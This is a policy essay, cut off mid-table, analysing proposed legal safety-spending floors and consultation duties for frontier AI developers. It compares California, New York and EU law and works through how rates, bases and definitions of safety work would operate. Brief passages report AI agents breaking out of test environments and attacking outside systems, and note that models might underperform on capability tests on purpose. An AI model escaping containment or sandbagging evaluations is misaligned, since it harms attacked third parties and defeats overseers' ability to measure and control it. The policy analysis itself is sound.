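# Compulsory safety spending and outside consultation for frontier AI developers

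## What is proposed and what AI law already requires

Lawmakers use the term "frontier developers" for the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require these companies to assess the dangers of their models and publish an account of how they manage them. The laws leave the companies almost entirely free to decide how much to spend on that work and whom to consult. A spending duty would require them to spend at least a set amount on safety, and a consultation duty would require them to consult the people their decisions affect before making those decisions. In late 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced a bill containing a version of the spending duty.

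### The two duties

Safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, is meant to reduce the harm AI systems may cause. People disagree about where to draw the line between safety work and capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

A spending floor is a legal minimum that a company must spend on a stated purpose. It is set as a percentage of a base, which could be revenue, research spending, or compute (the processing capacity a developer uses to train and run its models). If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and the law sets a rate of 10%, the floor is $1 billion. The effect depends on how much the developer already spends on safety. A company that already spends $1.2 billion only has to report it. A company that spends $600 million has to account for another $400 million. It can do so honestly, by paying for work that would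 not otherwise have happened, or by relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated spending as safety spending.

Under a spending floor, the company controls the money, picks the projects and employs the researchers. Under a levy, it pays into a fund that someone else runs. A voluntary pledge leaves the company in control but also free to stop. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. A signatory that fails to keep these commitments breaks no law. Public funding puts the cost on taxpayers and depends on which government is in power. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the US government's centre for assessing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British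 counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research.

A related proposal would take effect only above a certain level of danger, whereas an ordinary spending floor would always apply. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government prepare thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into other areas, including work that makes further automation safer.

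A consultation duty requires a company to seek the views of specified groups before it makes a specified decision. The groups are people outside the company whom the decision may harm or help, or their representatives. For instance, a law might make a developer consult hospitals and water companies before it releases a model that can break into computer systems. The company would still make the decision, but some versions add a duty to respond, which requires it to answer the advice publicly and give its reasons for rejecting any of it. Consultation differs from an outside audit, which checks a model or a company against a standard, because the people consulted can object to the standard itself or to the model's existence.

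### Why a developer might do too little

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. Those companies had not agreed to take part in the tests. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and the standard prediction is that a company will under-invest in preventing it.

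For illustration, suppose $100 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $500 million, so the testing is well worth doing. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $50 million, which is less than the testing costs. If the testing also delays a release by two months, the developer has even less reason to do it, because it loses some customers to a rival. For society, the rival's gain mostly offsets that loss.

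It is less certain that this describes real developers than that the arithmetic is right. Developers have selfish reasons to spend on safety, because a model that attacks strangers is hard to sell and staff who think their employer is reckless may leave. So the claim has to be that they spend too little, and nobody has measured the gap. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to regulators partly on the assumption that developers' incentives do not line up with the public interest. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and several other industry leaders endorsed the call. This is consistent with the assumption, since a company that could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage would have less need of its rivals' agreement.

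Courts could in principle give developers enough reason to spend on safety without a required minimum, by making them pay for all the damage they cause. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks its agents carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Liability may work better than a spending minimum for moderate harms, since it lets the developer find the cheapest precaution. It fails for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and would pay only after the disaster.

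The argument for consultation is that these same outsiders have no say in what the developer does. Shareholders can vote, customers can cancel and employees can resign, but a water company attacked by a stranger's AI agent can do none of these. It also knows things the developer doesn't, such as how many weeks its engineers need to repair a flaw in their software, so a developer that never asks may do harm without meaning to. The objection that legislators already represent these people, and that it is odd to give a private company the job of hearing them, has some force. But legislatures set general rules over months or years, while the company decides whether to release a particular model on a particular day.

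### Regulating inputs and procedure

Both duties have a feature that ought to make a lawmaker hesitate. Neither requires any model to be safe.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), classified regulation by the stage of a company's activity at which it applies. Technology-based rules prescribe the means. For example, a law might require developers to store their models on a certain type of secured hardware. Performance-based rules prescribe the result and leave the means open. Such a law might forbid the release of any model that gave usable help with a nerve agent in a standard test. Management-based rules apply earlier, at the planning stage, and require the company to study its own risks, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries in which companies differ greatly and the government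 has difficulty measuring results.

A consultation duty is a management-based rule because it adds a step to the company's decision-making. A spending floor fits poorly into this classification of rules. It leaves the method to the company, as a management-based rule does. But management-based regulation is meant to make a company think about its risks, and a company can meet a spending floor without doing so.

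Schuett and colleagues distinguish broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") from specific rules. Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with principles under close supervision and becoming more specific over time, because the risks are changing fast, many safety practices are immature, and regulators know less than developers do. They accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. A minimum spending percentage is about as specific as a rule can be, so on their reasoning it would have to be justified as an exception. The best argument for it is that it prescribes no technique that next year's research could make obsolete, although the percentage itself could also be wrong by then.

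The main objection to regulating inputs is that a company can provide them without improving safety. It can hire two hundred safety researchers and ignore their findings, use a huge amount of compute on a test that no plausible model would fail, or hold a public hearing when the release date is already set. Performance rules avoid this problem and are usually better where a regulator can observe the result in time.

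Defenders of input rules reply that a regulator can't judge developers by their results when the harm in question is a catastrophe. A developer whose practices carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A developer ten times safer has about a 99% chance. If both have clean records, the regulator has almost no way of telling which is safer, and waiting for the records to differ means waiting for a catastrophe. California's law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

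This reply succeeds against a regulator who waits for disasters, but it is much weaker against one who tests models, because test results and reports of near misses can arrive before release. The defenders can still argue that somebody must first invent the tests. If many safety practices are as immature as Schuett and colleagues suppose, a regulator will often want to require companies to pass tests that don't yet exist. A spending floor could fund the development of those tests. That seems a better argument for a floor than the difficulty of observing catastrophes, though it supports spending on this particular kind of safety work, not on whatever a company chooses to call safety.

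### The law as it stands

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It is an almost pure example of management-based regulation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it approaches specified high-risk situations. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act's text also provides for reports on any catastrophic risk arising from a developer's internal use of its own models. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the act is designed this way because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to specify the right precautions now, while waiting leaves the public exposed. The companies, which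 hold much of the expertise, therefore design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims.

SB 53 sets no amount that a developer must spend. It does create an indirect obligation, because a developer must comply with its own safety framework and pay for whatever the framework promises, but the developer decides what to promise. The penalty for breaking those promises is also modest. It is up to $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), which is a thousandth of the minimum damage the act counts as catastrophic. Even so, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill because it would make developers put significant time and resources into hypothetical risks at the expense of demonstrable harms. In effect, the association objected to SB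 53 as a spending mandate of unstated size. A law with an explicit minimum would meet the same opposition, and opponents could also dispute the amount.

SB 53 requires even less when it comes to outside input. CSIS reports that legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. A developer now only has to disclose whether it used one. People who might be hurt by an AI accident have no role in the process, and they would have trouble preparing for such a role because the act exempts incident reports and the internal-use assessments from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents.

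New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. Its first version required outside evaluation, but after fierce opposition the signed version requires only that developers disclose whether they used any. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since gone further and approved a bill, SB 315, that requires third-party auditing but doesn't give affected groups a say.

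The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These risks are broader than the American ones. CSIS notes that they include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so more people might count as affected. The Act does not require third-party evaluation of these models, and its few provisions on consulting outsiders fall well short of a general duty to consult them.

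The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a rule about resources. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory's management must ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk get resources appropriate to that risk, including staff, money, access to information and compute. Those are the right resources to list, but "appropriate" is a principle in Schuett and colleagues' sense. Unlike a fixed percentage, it can rise with the danger, but a developer devoting 2% of its compute to safety can defend that figure as appropriate, and so can one devoting 20%. The AI Office would have to show that the 2% figure was wrong without any benchmark in the text. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions, so the outside input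 it covers is limited to testing.

None of these instruments sets a numerical minimum for a frontier developer's safety work, and it appears that no law in force anywhere does. CSIS compared nine frameworks, six of them American state bills, and found that all nine require a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Bills in Congress build on the same pattern. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes transparency reports, incident reporting and independent verification.

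### Becker's bill and the governor's recommendations

Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would depart from this pattern. It would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, a report by the San Francisco public radio station KALW. Becker defended the bill by comparing AI to an aeroplane that nobody would board because it had a 10% chance of crashing.

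KALW's report gives no percentage and does not specify what "a percentage of their research" would be measured against. It could be research budgets, researchers' time or compute, which would produce very different minimums for a developer that spends most of its money on chips. The bill's formal status is also unclear. According to the headline, Becker is about to introduce it, but according to the text he is already doing so. The legislative calendar supports the headline, since CalMatters gives 7 December 2026 as the day legislators return to Sacramento and can propose new bills. Becker was also in the middle of a two-day forum on what safety research developers do and where the gaps are. Any defensible percentage would have to be based on the answers, so he may not have settled on one.

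Newsom's administration was working on its own plans at the same time. In September he had ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and the governor's office announced it two days later. Its recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of the companies, independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

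The governor's own summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes neither a spending floor nor a consultation duty, and neither does the longer list that CalMatters published. Two items on that list come close to a spending floor. One is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, but it would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than safety work. The other would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would tell a regulator part of what they put into capabilities research but nothing about what they put into safety. The state consulted four outside experts in preparing the report, but the published lists do not propose that companies consult the people their models affect. The report covers only catastrophic risk,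 so it leaves out many of those people, including workers who lose jobs and children whom chatbots harm.

Becker's bill may have a better chance than the record of earlier state bills suggests. CSIS found that, up to June 2026, the most burdensome state proposals had failed and those that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. It also found that the emergency shutdown power, or "kill switch", had lost its support. Five months later, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a bill containing a kill switch, was asking for one. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that by late November his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed within 30 days, before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

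## How a spending floor is set

A spending floor comes down to one multiplication:

required safety spending = rate × base

Becker's bill, as announced, sets neither the rate nor the base it applies to. The base matters at least as much as the rate, though people mostly argue about the rate because a third sounds far stricter than 2%. A hypothetical developer earns $40 billion a year, spends $25 billion on research and has a compute bill of $30 billion, and the last two figures overlap because much of the compute is for research. It puts 4% of its compute, or $1.2 billion, into safety work.

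| Floor | Required safety spending | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of revenue | $0.8 billion | none |
| 25% of compute | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| One third of research spending | $8.3 billion | $7.1 billion |

Under the revenue floor, the company reports spending 50% more than the minimum and does not change its spending. Either of the other floors would require it to spend six or seven times as much on safety as it does now.

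Those shortfalls assume that the company moves money to safety from other uses. If it kept all its other work and added safety work on top, every added dollar would also increase the base, raising the compute floor to $9.6 billion and the research floor to $11.9 billion. The research floor also depends on whether the law counts safety work in the base. A third of all research spending is $8.3 billion, but if the base excluded safety work, the company could comply by shifting research money until safety spending reached $6.25 billion.

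### Choosing the base

Revenue is the easiest base to check because auditors already examine it. A floor based on revenue also doesn't make an extra training run more expensive, since the company owes the same amount however it spends its income. But revenue is a poor guide to how much dangerous research a company does, since a developer that trains a very powerful model without selling anything would owe nothing.

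Anthropic's accounts show how quickly the ratio of revenue to research spending can change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while its compute and infrastructure bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. A floor of 2% of revenue would have risen from $23 million to $326 million. To match a floor of 25% of compute spending, a revenue-based floor would have had to be 50% of revenue in the first period and 14% in the second. A legislature seems unlikely to choose 50%, and any rate it did choose would have been badly out of date within a year.

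The law would also have to specify which year's revenue counts. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. If the 2026 floor were 2% of the previous year's revenue, Anthropic would have to spend at least $92 million that year, while 2% of its third-quarter revenue alone would be $336 million.

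Research spending is closer to the activity that worries people. If the floor were a third of research spending, the company would have to spend $1 on safety for every $2 of other research, which would make it more expensive to expand capabilities research. But the company has some say over what it books as research, and it can reduce the required safety spending by moving engineers who improve a model into a product team.

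The share of a company's compute that goes to research also changes from year to year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A law requiring a third of research compute to go to safety would therefore have claimed about 25% of OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and about 17% in 2025.

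Basing the floor on total compute avoids most of this problem, because the company can't shrink the base by relabeling what its chips do. But the floor then rises with ordinary customer use, so a developer owes more safety research when its chatbot gets more use. The regulator must also choose a unit. A floor measured in dollars is lower for a company that makes its own chips cheaply, as Google can, than for one that rents the same capacity. Chip-hours avoid this price difference but aren't comparable across different chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so the regulator would need a conversion table, updated with each new generation of chips.

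The last candidate is staff. A law could require, say, a fifth of a developer's researchers to work on safety. Headcount is easy to understand, and experienced people may be the scarcest thing safety research needs. But researchers can't run many experiments without chips. A staff count also measures less of the research effort as AI systems do more of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A company could meet a headcount rule with a few hundred people while nearly all of its agents worked on capabilities.

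Total compute seems the best of the four bases for a company that does little except AI, provided that someone can check how the company divides its compute. If nobody can, revenue is the fallback.

### Measuring a conglomerate

All of these bases are harder to apply to Google, because most of its business isn't AI development. Suppose a conglomerate earns $400 billion a year, mainly from advertising. If all of its revenue counts, a 2% floor comes to $8 billion, ten times what the hypothetical developer owes, even if the two do the same amount of AI research. If only AI revenue counts, the conglomerate has to decide how much of the price of an advertisement to attribute to the model that wrote the answer beside it. It can defend a wide range of figures and will presumably prefer a low one.

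Existing proposals already use revenue and research spending, but for the easier task of deciding which developers to cover. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that builds on a framework it published in June 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes that framework as covering developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Lori Trahan's office, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the act's sponsors, likewise described its coverage as tied to substantial research and development investment.

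Rough accounting is enough to apply a threshold. Whether Google earns $20 billion or $60 billion from AI, it earns more than $500 million. Under a 2% floor, the difference between those two estimates would change its required spending by $800 million a year. So a legislature couldn't simply take the definitions from a coverage rule and multiply by a rate. It would need rules for dividing shared income and shared costs, like those that tax authorities use for multinational companies, and companies employ many accountants to deal with such rules.

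Compute is somewhat easier to divide than revenue, because a chip is running a particular job at any given moment. A law could count only the chips that train or run large general-purpose models and leave out those that serve videos. Legislators would still have to decide how to treat a search engine that uses such a model for every query.

### OpenAI's pledge and the date of the base

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, pledging 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to research on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. The words "secured to date" affected the size of the pledge more than the percentage did, because they excluded any compute OpenAI secured later.

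Suppose a developer had secured chips that could do 100 units of work a year when it made such a pledge, and its capacity then doubled annually. Over four years it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, for a total of 1,500. If the pledge meant a fifth of the original chips, the safety team would get 20 units a year, or 80 in total. That is about 5% of the four-year total and 2.5% of the final year's compute. If it meant a fifth of everything the developer would have, the team would get 300 units. Commentators at the time disagreed about which OpenAI meant. "Secured" was also unclear, since a company can sign a contract for chips years before it receives them.

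Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the team had at times struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded it the same month, less than a year into the four-year period. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the promised compute the team received. Even if it had, an outsider would have had trouble telling whether it had met the pledge, because the pledge set no yearly amount and named no starting total.

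A statute could avoid this by applying the rate to the compute a developer actually uses each quarter. The floor would grow with the company, and any shortfall would be visible within months. If OpenAI's promise had worked this way, it would still have been weak because it was voluntary, but everyone would have known when the company broke it.

### What developers spend on safety now

The best public figure on current spending covers one company for one week. According to Mint, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI systems. Anthropic chose the week and measured the shares itself, and Gan notes that the measurement relied on best-effort labels. No other frontier developer seems to have published anything comparable.

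The base has already caused confusion. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported the range as 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources", which a reader would take to mean all of them. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical, safety work received about $360 million of that, or 4% of the total bill. Six percent of the total bill would have been about $540 million.

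On these rough numbers, over six months Anthropic would have just met a floor of 2% of revenue ($326 million) but fallen about $1.9 billion short of a floor of 25% of compute. The numbers exclude its safety researchers' pay, which might count towards a revenue floor but not a compute floor.

The Indian Express, describing a draft of Anthropic's stock-market filing that Reuters had reviewed, reports that the company gave no figure for its spending on safety research and told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Anthropic also told them that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A spending floor would interfere with that competition.

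Some safety measures can reduce a developer's revenue without adding to its spending. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Such a delay may cost more than a year of safety research does, since new models bring in customers, but it would not count towards a spending floor. A developer under pressure to show spending might even prefer to buy more tests rather than wait.

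In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the industry coordinated on slowing down. A developer that thought its current split was right regardless of its rivals would have no reason to expect a shift, so this is some evidence that competition affects the 6%. The paper doesn't give the direction or size of the shift, which leaves open whether Anthropic would spend more on safety if its rivals had to.

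### Where the proposed rates come from

The most prominent proposal is that AI companies and governments put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known researchers called for this in October 2023, as Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* reported, and *Science* published a version of their paper in 2024. Bengio's stated reason was that AI was progressing much faster than the precautions. That is a good reason to spend more, but it would support a quarter or a half equally well. "Ethical use" covers more than preventing catastrophes, so a company could satisfy the proposal by reducing bias in hiring software.

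Setting the floor at a third of research funding is best read as a judgement that safety should be a large part of the field. Such judgements are legitimate in politics, and legislatures often choose round numbers. But a company that challenged the rate in court would ask how it was chosen, and the answer would be that eminent people thought it was about right.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy scenarios, proposed a different rate as part of a plan to slow capabilities research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government require developers to use at least, for example, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. This would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how much safety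 research the world needs, and somebody who wants a floor without a slowdown would need a separate justification for using it.

Lifland and colleagues say they spent most of a week on the proposal and give the percentages only as examples. They would have the government adjust the minimums using a measure of how capable the best models are, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Adjustment helps because a rate that suits today's models may be wrong for next year's, but it also gives developers a reason to score badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest including some private tests to make the index harder to game. That would stop a company from preparing for particular questions, though probably not from making its model underperform on purpose.

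Fist and colleagues ask that any intervention avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious developers. Unlike many other rules, a floor set at a fixed rate meets that condition, because it costs most for the company that now spends least on safety. A rule that required every developer to raise its safety spending by half would punish those that had started early.

### How much is worth spending

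Economists have tried to calculate an amount. Charles Jones of Stanford University asked in 2025 how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI destroys it. He starts from how governments value ordinary safety measures, such as crash barriers. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. This figure counts only the benefit to people alive now, so it doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

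That gives the value of removing the risk, but the right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money removes. A government should spend nothing if even a trillion dollars of research would not reduce the risk, but if the first few billion would halve it, the government should spend them at once and then reassess whether to spend more. Jones's method therefore needs two numbers that nobody has measured, the size of the risk and the productivity of safety research. People who think both are near zero can accept his reasoning and still oppose a floor.

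A second difficulty in turning such a result into a rate is that it describes what a whole society should spend. In the United States, 1% of output is about $300 billion, ten times the invented developer's compute bill, and no rate on a single company's budget could raise that much. Gan notes that Jones, on the last page, raises the question of taxing GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, to fund safety research, but such a tax would be a levy rather than a spending floor.

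### Who gives up the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes a regulator has already decided that safety research needs more compute, and asks whether that compute should come from serving customers or from capabilities research. Gan's model has one developer, which starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety research. The developer's total compute doubles every six months. Over 18 months, its AI systems go from automating programmers' work to outperforming the top human experts.

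The model considers the risk of a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of this risk builds up with each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both parts. Half of the initial rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer learns from watching the systems it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

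If *H* is the danger added up over the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed, Gan sets *P* at 75%, which makes *H* about 1.39. The regulator can then change the split, as long as customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the period and no level of capability arrives more than a year late.

If the safety share is constant and the extra compute is taken from customers, the regulator can raise safety research to at most 14.8% of compute. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the regulator instead starts the share at more than a third and lowers it in steps, reaching 5% when the developer is halfway to the final level of capability. Early knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less when compute is taken early because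 there is less of it and the models are worse. If the probability starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. *H* falls by nearly half from either starting point.

None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. If the 75% is too high, or a year's pause would achieve less than that, the policy would also achieve less. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a variant where it continues, a fixed split chosen under the same limits leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%. The case for spending early depends partly on this assumption, and partly on safety research not becoming much more productive as models improve. If researchers can learn most of what they need to know only from models that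 don't yet exist, a floor that starts high and falls would waste a lot of money.

Who should give up compute for safety, which is Gan's question, depends on what happens to the compute that capabilities research no longer needs at the end. Taking a percentage point from research delays the final models by about three days. This gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, so each unit of compute taken from research removes 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for the better models and for the chips that research will release. If customers could use all of those chips straight away, the delay would deprive them of a lot, so it would be better to take the compute from them now. If they could use none, research should give up some as well. The answer switches when customers would receive about 64% of the compute at the end.

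It also switches if the developer already puts more than 64% of its compute into capabilities research, because taking one point from a large research budget delays research less. Gan observes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and concludes from those accounts that the compute for safety should come from research. Gan notes that the figure includes free users and internal use, but the conclusion still seems less secure than Gan makes it sound. Tom's Hardware estimates that excluding free users lowers the figure to 66%. Excluding the 6% of research compute that went to safety leaves about 62%, just below the switching point. These figures are lower bounds, so Gan may well be right, but the accounts aren't enough to show it.

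The model is more useful for estimating the losses a floor would cause than for choosing a floor. Under its formula for the value of services, a constant floor of 25% of compute, taken entirely from customers' share, would leave customers with 25% of compute and reduce the value of their services by about a quarter during the period. That is more than twice the loss Gan allows the regulator to impose. A legislature could decide that the loss was worth accepting, but it would want to know who would bear it, and a spending floor alone leaves that choice to the developer.

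### Why a safety floor does not cap capabilities research

A developer that can choose where the extra compute for safety comes from may take it all from serving customers and leave capabilities research uncut. Suppose instead that the invented developer takes it all from research. Of its $30 billion compute bill, $9 billion goes to serving customers, $1.2 billion to safety and $19.8 billion to capabilities research. To meet a floor of 25%, it raises safety spending to $7.5 billion and cuts capabilities research to $13.5 billion, a reduction of almost a third.

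The invented developer then buys more chips. When its compute bill reaches $60 billion, the same percentages give $15 billion to safety and $27 billion to capabilities research, more than the $19.8 billion it spent on capabilities research before the law. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and treats this as a fast case. At that pace, the developer's spending on capabilities research would return to its old level in a little over three months. If the compute bill doubled once a year, this would take between six and seven months.

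The floor still makes a difference, because compute for safety research doubles too, and without the law the developer would have had even more compute for capabilities. If safety research needs a fixed amount of compute to solve a fixed set of problems, growth means the floor provides that amount sooner. But if each gain in capability creates new problems, a constant share may only be enough to stop the number of unsolved problems from growing.

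The pair of minimums that Lifland and colleagues suggest would work more like a cap, since it limits capabilities research to 5% of compute, or $1.5 billion for this developer. But with the compute bill doubling every six months, that 5% would pass $19.8 billion in about 22 months. Lifland and colleagues would let the government adjust the minimums before then. They also propose more direct limits, such as letting companies automate their research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A lawmaker who wants to slow capabilities research would do better to limit it directly, in chip-hours or by capability, and use a spending floor only to make safety research grow along with the rest of the company.

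## Deciding what counts as safety work

How strict a spending floor is depends on how the law defines safety work. The invented developer with a $30 billion compute bill would fall $6.3 billion short of a floor of 25% of compute. It puts $19.8 billion of compute into capabilities research, and if the law let it count a third of that as safety work, it would comply without changing how it uses any of its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes compute reports that would separate safety research from other AI research. What the public would learn from those reports would depend on the same definition.

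### Work that reduces harm and improves the product

Some work is easy to classify. Designing a faster training algorithm is capabilities research, and checking whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is safety work. But developers also put a lot of compute into work that both reduces harm and improves the product.

The most important example is training a model to follow instructions. Developers do much of this through preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about losing control of AI helped to develop the method, because a model that does what people ask seems less dangerous than one that pursues something else. The method also turned language models into a product that ordinary people wanted to use. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained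 this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times its size that had not been.

Finding a model's faults also serves both safety and the developer's business. A developer that discovers its coding agent deleting files without permission has found a danger that could also drive customers away. Security serves both purposes too. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Protecting them keeps a dangerous model from criminals and the company's most valuable property from its rivals.

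Richard Ren and colleagues tried to separate safety from capability by measurement in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that measure. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated closely with it, and many also rose with training compute. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as the result of safety research, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

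A benchmark can measure something valuable even if its scores rise with general capability. If bigger models tell fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But the developer would have made the bigger model anyway, and a spending floor is meant to pay for improvements that would not otherwise happen. Ren and colleagues proposed defining safety research as a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". That definition would exclude research on any serious problem that shrinks as models improve, even if the research would solve it years sooner.

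The study used models and benchmarks from 2024. By late 2026, people seeking a legal definition were trying to classify how companies use their chips instead of what their benchmarks measure. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to reliably identify the work that will improve capabilities. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way even when they disagree about how useful a piece of work is, which is probably the most a law can aim for.

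### Six activities under four tests

A law could define safety work by listing the activities that count, or by why a company does the work, whether the work improves capabilities, or whether the company publishes it. The table applies these four tests to preference training, security and four other activities. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Misuse classifiers are programs that monitor conversations with a model and block dangerous requests. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Content moderation keeps spam, abuse and sexual material out of a product. The list column assumes a legislature that cares mainly about catastrophes, as California's did when it passed SB 53.

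| Activity | Statutory list | Purpose | Effect on capabilities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Counts | Counts | Counts unless it helps to improve models | Counts if published |
| Misuse classifiers | Counts | Counts | Counts | Mostly fails, since attackers could use the details |
| Security | Counts | Disputed | Counts | Mostly fails, for the same reason |
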